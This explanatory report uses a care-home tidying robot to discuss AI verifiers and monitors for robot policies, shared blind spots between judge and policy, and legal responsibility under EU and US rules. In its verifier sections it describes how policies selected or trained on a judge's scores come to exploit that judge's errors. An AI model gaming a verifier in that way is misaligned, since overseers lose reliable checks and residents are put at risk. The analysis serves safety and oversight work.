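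The two GPT models are too slow to choose movements. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would either travel 3.7 metres while waiting for GPT-6 Astra or have to stand still between chunks. Despite the wait, neither GPT model achieved a higher success rate than the small verifier.

CoVer takes only about 8 milliseconds, and nearly all the remaining time is spent generating candidates. Each extra candidate adds about 26 milliseconds, so the 40 candidates used in the success tests would take roughly 1.1 seconds on the same hardware, slightly over the limit. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) warns that such delays can make a real robot's movements jerky. Its researchers saved 60 to 80 milliseconds with four candidates by reusing shared calculations, compiling the software and dropping weak candidates early.

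A decision that arrives in time may still be based on old information. If the software takes 0.65 seconds to choose a chunk of actions and the robot then spends a full second carrying it out, the last action depends on an image 1.65 seconds old. A verifier therefore can't replace the distance limits and brakes that protect a resident who steps in front of the robot.

Using a small verifier is another way to keep delay low. Hsieh and colleagues let π0.5 attempt each task 100 times, recorded which attempts succeeded, and trained a network with about half a million parameters to predict success from the camera images, the proposed movement and the robot's recent actions. In simulation, using this network to choose between two candidate movements raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%, while choosing at random gave 77.5%. On three real tasks, the rate rose from 44.7% to 67.3%.

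### Scoring recordings of a robot's work

Delay matters much less after a job is finished. A vision-language model can review the night's recordings and pick out the few that a person should see. Some methods have the model estimate how complete the task looks in each frame, while others use the probability the model assigns to the answer that the task is done.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found a consistent trade-off. Human judgements come closest to what people want from the task but take a lot of effort to collect. Scores from a trained model take little effort and are available throughout an attempt, but they depend on how well that model handles new situations. The scores that take the least effort come from the policy's own calculations and describe the policy more than the result.

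Leading vision-language models still make mistakes on recordings that people find easy, such as counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Their accuracy also depends on the kind of video. One verifier in the survey was eight percentage points less accurate on video generated by a world model than on real recordings of the same tasks. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it was measured on recordings like the buyer's own.

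A high task-completion score does not show that a policy is safe. In the benchmarks that Wan and colleagues reviewed, policies that completed more tasks were no safer. RoboRisk is a partial exception, but it still required a separate judgement of harm. In the care home, a judge that scores only tidiness would give full marks for an empty space beside a resident's bed, even if the resident needed what had been there.

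### A judge that doesn't know the building

That failure happens because the judge has never learned that the resident needs her walking frame. Verifiers often cope with new settings better than the policies they check, as RoboMonkey did with unfamiliar objects. But when the CoVer researchers gave RoboMonkey their difficult instructions, its verifier no longer picked the best actions. They attribute this to the instructions differing from its training data.

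The integrator can supply some of the missing knowledge. A model that reviews plans in words could receive the current care plans along with the robot's plan. To train a small verifier, the care home could record successes and failures in its own corridors and have nurses label them. But Hsieh and colleagues' network needs a separate training run for each task and never receives the instruction. If a nurse tells the robot to leave one meal tray alone, a verifier trained on clearing trays may still favour the movement that picks it up.

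Lack of access to records can limit a monitor more than lack of ability. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a deployer may have a capable monitor but lack the logs, the record of tool calls or the version history the monitor needs. If the robot's provider keeps its planning records private, the care home's judge will have to work from video alone. Buyers should negotiate access to such records before they sign a contract.

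### Shared blind spots

A judge can also know the building and still miss exactly the cases that the policy gets wrong. Suppose 5% of a robot's proposed actions are unsafe, and a judge misses 10% of unsafe actions. If its misses are unrelated to the policy's errors, it lets through

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5% of all actions. But a supplier may have measured the 10% on mistakes that other systems made. If the judge learned from the same data as the policy, it may miss 60% of this policy's mistakes and let through 3%. In 10,000 proposed actions, that is 300 unsafe ones instead of 50.

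A verifier can be expected to miss some of the same problems as the policy it checks. RoboMonkey's verifier learned to prefer whatever human demonstrators did, from the same kind of demonstrations that VLA models learn from. If no demonstrator worked near a frail person, neither the policy nor the verifier has learned what to do there. This problem is worse for scores that come from the policy itself. Wan and colleagues warn that a failure that looks familiar to the policy may get a high score.

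Adding judges helps more when they make different errors. CoVer averages three verifiers that have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. This improves accuracy by cancelling out their individual errors, but it can't cancel an error that all three learned from the data. In the example above, a second judge that missed 10% of the 300 remaining unsafe actions would leave 30, while one that missed 60% would leave 180.

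More varied judges might use another company's model, a different sensor or a written rule. Wan and colleagues describe rules that return a margin, which is positive when the robot has met a requirement and negative when it has not. For example, the care home could require every walking frame to be within 1 metre of its owner's bed when the robot leaves the room:

margin = 1 − distance from frame to bed

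A frame 0.4 metres away gives a margin of 0.6, and one in a cupboard 5 metres away gives −4. The rule needs a reliable way to locate the frame, but it doesn't depend on tidiness, even though the policy treats frames as clutter.

People can measure how much a judge's blind spots overlap with a policy's by auditing a random sample of the actions the judge approved. Suppose the judge approved every safe action in the example. A sample of 200 approvals would contain about one unsafe action if the judge's misses were independent, and about six if it missed 60% of the unsafe actions. At 20 seconds per action, the audit takes 67 minutes, which is reasonable once a month but not every night. The sample has to include approvals that look uninteresting, because a shared blind spot produces no warnings. The auditor also has to know the residents, or the audit will have the same blind spot.

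A judge needs to be more reliable when it is used to select actions or train a policy than when it only reviews actions. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors actions that the judge overrates. If one candidate in 100 is bad but gets an excellent score, at least one such candidate will appear in 2% of sets of two, 15% of sets of 16 and 33% of sets of 40. Training a policy on the judge's scores makes the problem worse, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. According to Wan and colleagues, researchers have studied this problem closely in language models but hardly at all in robots, and no shared benchmark yet tests how easily a policy can exploit a robot verifier.

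### When there is no plan to read

Critique and debate require a plan or claim that someone can dispute. A general-purpose model that directs a robot may write "take the walking frame to the cupboard" before anything moves, and a judge or a nurse can object to that. A VLA model turns images directly into movements without first writing a plan. Some newer planners predict future scenes as lists of numbers with no obvious meaning to people, so a judge cannot check their reasoning by reading it.

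One approach is to make the robot's predictions visible. A world model can predict the outcome of a proposed movement, and a vision-language model can assess that outcome, though the assessment is only as reliable as the prediction. Wan and colleagues describe systems of this kind that choose between actions by their predicted results, and others that reject an action if it leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

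Another approach is to read the policy's internal activations, as some failure monitors do. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this was 5 to 20,000 times faster than asking an external model, but their monitor estimates only progress through a task, not whether the task is appropriate.

A third option is to require a readable plan for the decisions that matter most. The integrator could let the VLA model control how the gripper closes on a sock, but require the robot to output a written plan of which room it will enter and which belongings it will move. A judge could compare each plan with the care plan in a few seconds, while the robot waits at the door. Because the policy may not follow the written plan, a separate check should confirm afterwards that the robot moved only the objects listed. If the check fails, the robot should stay out of the next bedroom until a nurse has looked at it.

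## Who is responsible after a system is moved or changed

Suppose the tidying robot puts a resident's walking frame in the cupboard, and she gets up in the night without it, falls and breaks her hip. At least three organisations could have prevented this: the provider that trained the policy, the integrator that adapted the robot to the building, and the deployer, which is the care home.

### What each organisation knows

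The details in the table are illustrative, and the last row is a reasonable division of duties, not a statement of the law.

| | Provider | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | What the policy learned in private homes and where it fails | What changed: the gripper, the camera and the fine-tuning | Which residents need which belongings, and who is on shift |
| Can change | The base model, by sending updates | Hardware, fine-tuning, settings and the robot's map | Rooms, working hours, staffing and care plans |
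| Should answer for | Limits it did not disclose, and faulty updates | Untested changes, and settings left over from private homes | Use outside the agreed conditions, and untrained or overloaded staff |

The provider knows that the robot treats objects on the floor as clutter, and the care home knows that a resident needs her walking frame beside the bed. The integrator works with both organizations, so it is best placed to connect the two facts. But it may be a small local firm with little access to the model.

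Stanford Law School recommends that the companies involved agree on their duties by contract before the system goes into use. The contract should cover access for testing, technical documents, preservation of evidence, notice of updates, cooperation after incidents and the authority to suspend operation. One party should remain clearly responsible for the system in use, and a deployer should not be able to excuse itself by blaming its suppliers. The provider and deployer must also tell each other about changes. If the deployer fits a wider gripper without telling the provider, the provider will test its next update on the old one.

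### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against inattention. Uber had helped to cause the crash, but prosecutors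 charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The night nurse could be in the same position. The robot's log would show that she approved "tidy room 14", but the installer's decision to keep the household list of clutter might not appear anywhere. If the manager disciplines her and closes the case, the list will stay as it is and the next nurse will face the same risk. Investigators should therefore ask whether she had the information, time and authority to prevent the accident before they ask what she did.

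*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a more general remedy from the researcher Ben Green, who proposes moving from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. The organisation would have to justify and evaluate its use of a system, and a democratic body would review and approve it. Green was writing about government algorithms. Requiring managers to justify their reliance on the nurse seems sensible in any setting, though a public vote on every care-home robot would be excessive.

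### Oversight and changed purposes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under other EU safety laws.

The human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. They can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though awareness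 alone may not prevent it.

Responsibility can pass to another company when a system changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A system's purpose can change without any technical change. For example, a company that prompts an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

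A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on recent applications, adjusts the scoring weights or uses it for more kinds of job.

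Software agents raise a harder problem because they can take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to them. An office assistant with access to personnel files might start comparing candidates as one step in a larger task. Schnurr argues that Article 25 suits such cases poorly because it depends on somebody having changed the system's purpose.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model can also make a company the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. Few integrators will come near it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training can greatly change a model's behaviour, so compute is a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed.

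When responsibility passes to a new provider under Article 25, the original provider must share technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An integrator needs this information and access. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr also finds no direct duty for the company making the change to tell the original provider.

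Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws.

### Why machinery law matters more for the robot

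The same amendments removed most AI in machines from the AI Act's direct scope. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that legislators did not want manufacturers to have to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. If the tidying robot's AI is high-risk because it is part of a machine, Articles 14 and 25 will not apply to it directly.

Instead, the European Commission has to add similar requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect, including human oversight, quality management and record-keeping. The Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland notes that the list also includes monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 25 and also Article 26, under which deployers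 must give human supervisors the necessary training, authority and support. National law may fill that gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets member states set rules to protect people who install or use machines.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do, and workers can die if the AI fails. The amendments do require equivalent protection, and the deadline is the same as for other products. Whether workers and residents lose any protection will depend on rules the Commission has not yet written.

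The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (AREA, *Legislative Update July 2026*, 2026). Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations (Taylor Wessing, *New rules for machinery products*, 2023). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines substantial modification narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. As a result, the machine must need either new guards or protective devices that require altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

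The table applies this definition to the care home. No court has tested these readings.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Wider, heavier gripper | Yes, if the robot needs extra measures to stay stable |
| Camera mounted higher | Probably not, unless it makes new protective devices necessary |
| Fine-tuning on 150 demonstrations | Probably not, for the same reason |
| New building and residents, same robot | No, because nobody has modified the machine |

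The last row leaves a serious gap, because moving an unmodified robot into a care home can create the walking-frame hazard without making anyone a new manufacturer. Article 25 covers changes of purpose without technical changes, but it doesn't apply directly to this robot. Other rules partly fill the gap. Machines have to be safe under conditions a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which might include sales to care homes. An integrator that sells the adapted robot under its own name would probably count as the manufacturer in any case.

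The move could determine whether the Machinery Regulation applies. The regulation excludes some household appliances intended for domestic use, which other EU safety laws cover. The original robot might qualify for this exclusion, but a version sold for care homes probably would not.

It is also unclear whether an outside body would have to assess the robot. The European Parliament lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that need such an assessment. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation does not define the term, so it may or may not cover a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training. If a conventional controller handles all the safety functions, the learned policy may not need outside assessment. That is reasonable for collisions, because the controller can brake the robot whatever the policy does,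 but braking cannot ensure that a walking frame stays beside a bed.

If a machine counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover its behaviour after sale, including the space it moves in and the tasks it performs, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. Manufacturers have little detailed guidance on how to do this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet, although the basic safety requirements still apply.

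Compensation for injuries comes under separate laws. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) notes that nobody has tested existing product liability and consumer laws on robots of this kind. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer under the directive. Where product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition, so the Machinery Regulation's narrow test may also help determine who has to compensate an injured resident.

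### Standards and safety cases

Laws usually set general requirements and leave the engineering details to standards. Barez argues that industrial robot standards assumed engineers could map a robot's path and put a cage or laser barrier around it. *Embodied AI in Action*, a 2026 white paper by Li, Schmitt and colleagues from a panel of the engineering society SAE, notes that many standards predate machines that learn. Companies are therefore unsure what evidence to provide, who is liable and what they must do after a sale.

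The table compares three approaches.

| Standard | Covers | Assumes | Why learned policies are difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Integrators can assess a defined task in a defined workspace | A worded instruction can lead to movements nobody listed |
| ISO 25785-1, begun in 2025 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Engineers can specify how the robot stays or becomes stable | A learned controller may be what keeps the robot upright |
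| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products | Developers can support a safety argument with evidence | An update or a move can make the evidence out of date |

ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, which suits the division of duties in the care home. The standard can still work with a learned policy if separate, predictable components limit speed and force. But it is meant for industrial settings, so ISO 13482, which was first published in 2014 and covers personal care robots, is a better starting point for the tidying robot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards and social questions.

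UL 4600 takes a more flexible approach. It asks the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Each claim in the argument needs evidence, and each assumption has to be explicit. For the care home, part of the case might read as follows:

- **Claim:** The robot will not leave a resident without her walking frame.
- **Argument:** Frames stay in racks, and the robot cannot enter the area around a rack.
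- **Evidence:** The robot stayed out of that area in every test, including tests in dim light.
- **Assumption:** Staff and residents always return frames to the racks.

Anyone who has worked in a care home would probably question this assumption. If a resident leaves her walking frame beside a chair, the safety argument no longer holds, even if the robot did well in the tests. The integrator then has to add another safeguard or narrow the claim. A safety case makes such gaps easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for them, and a well-written case can make weak evidence seem convincing. The case is most useful when an independent reviewer tries to disprove it and the company reopens it after every move or update.

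### Recalls and permits for American robotaxis

American law relies more on correcting defects after sale. No federal agency approves a new car model in advance. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. If it later finds a safety defect, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and then fix it free of charge. An American recall can be a software update, whereas in EU machinery law "recall" means getting a product back from its users.

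Waymo described a software recall in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, so the same unusual scene led to the same mistake. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the crashes, finished in January and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February.

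Regulators can respond to a defect only if they know what happened. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here it added to her injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response. Its early reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California also suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

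California also requires a company to state its cars' operational design domain (ODD) when it applies for a permit, and to get the state's approval before changing it. Companies often extend an ODD in stages. Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix with its own employees as passengers in January 2024, and opened freeway trips to the public in three metropolitan areas in November 2025.

The care home could extend its robot's ODD in the same way, from corridors by day to empty bedrooms and then occupied ones, with new evidence at each stage.

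### When an update reaches the whole fleet

When all the robots in a fleet run the same policy, one update can introduce the same fault into hundreds of buildings overnight. Suppose a provider has 2,000 robots in use and updates them all at once. If the update causes one incident per 1,000 robot-nights, the provider should expect two incidents a night (these numbers are illustrative).

The provider could instead send it to 200 robots for two weeks, which gives 2,800 robot-nights. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

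1 − 0.999²⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

The expected number of incidents during the trial is 2.8, compared with 28 if the whole fleet ran the update for the same two weeks. A trial on only 20 robots would have a 24% chance of producing an incident, so the provider could easily miss the fault and release the update to everyone.

The trial works only if the first group resembles the rest of the fleet. If all 200 robots are in private homes, the trial may reveal nothing about walking frames in care homes. Staff also have to report incidents, including times when they carry a frame back to the bedside themselves.

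Updating one AI system can cause problems in another that nobody changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those estimates to set its alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. But the alarm system was validated on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse. The two systems have different providers, and possibly neither provider has made a substantial modification.

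After an update to the tidying robot's policy, the integrator has to recalibrate the robot's failure monitor. The care home should also be able to refuse or postpone an update and return to the previous version. Otherwise, the provider can change the robot's behaviour when nobody at the home is ready.

### Whether strict duties discourage adaptation

Schnurr warns that if too many changes count as substantial, companies may stop improving their systems to avoid another assessment. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies have an interest in lighter duties. The concern is still reasonable. The AI Act's transitional rules could have the same effect. If a high-risk model was on the market before the deadline, its provider may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. The provider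 may therefore be tempted to leave a known weakness unfixed.

This argument is strongest for local adaptation. A careful integrator would take walking frames off the list of clutter, record demonstrations in occupied rooms and add new safeguards. If these changes made a small firm legally responsible for the entire robot, it might install the household version unchanged, which would be more dangerous.

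The duties need not discourage this work. A provider can use the original assessment to plan for some changes, such as lower speeds, new no-go areas and a shorter list of items treated as clutter, so that they do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr also notes that under EU product guidance, a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. This helps less with learned policies, because fine-tuning a robot to clear trays may damage its response to "leave that one". The integrator has to retest other skills before it can say they are unaffected.

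Exempting small updates creates another risk, since ten of them can add up to a very different robot. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor changes has become substantial, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' work. For the care home, comparing the robot each year with the version it originally tested would be a modest burden.

A better rule for moved robots would depend on the new setting as well as on changes to the machine. Whoever puts a household robot into a care home would have to produce evidence that it is safe there, even if nobody had altered it. A careful integrator's extra demonstrations and tests would help it meet that duty.
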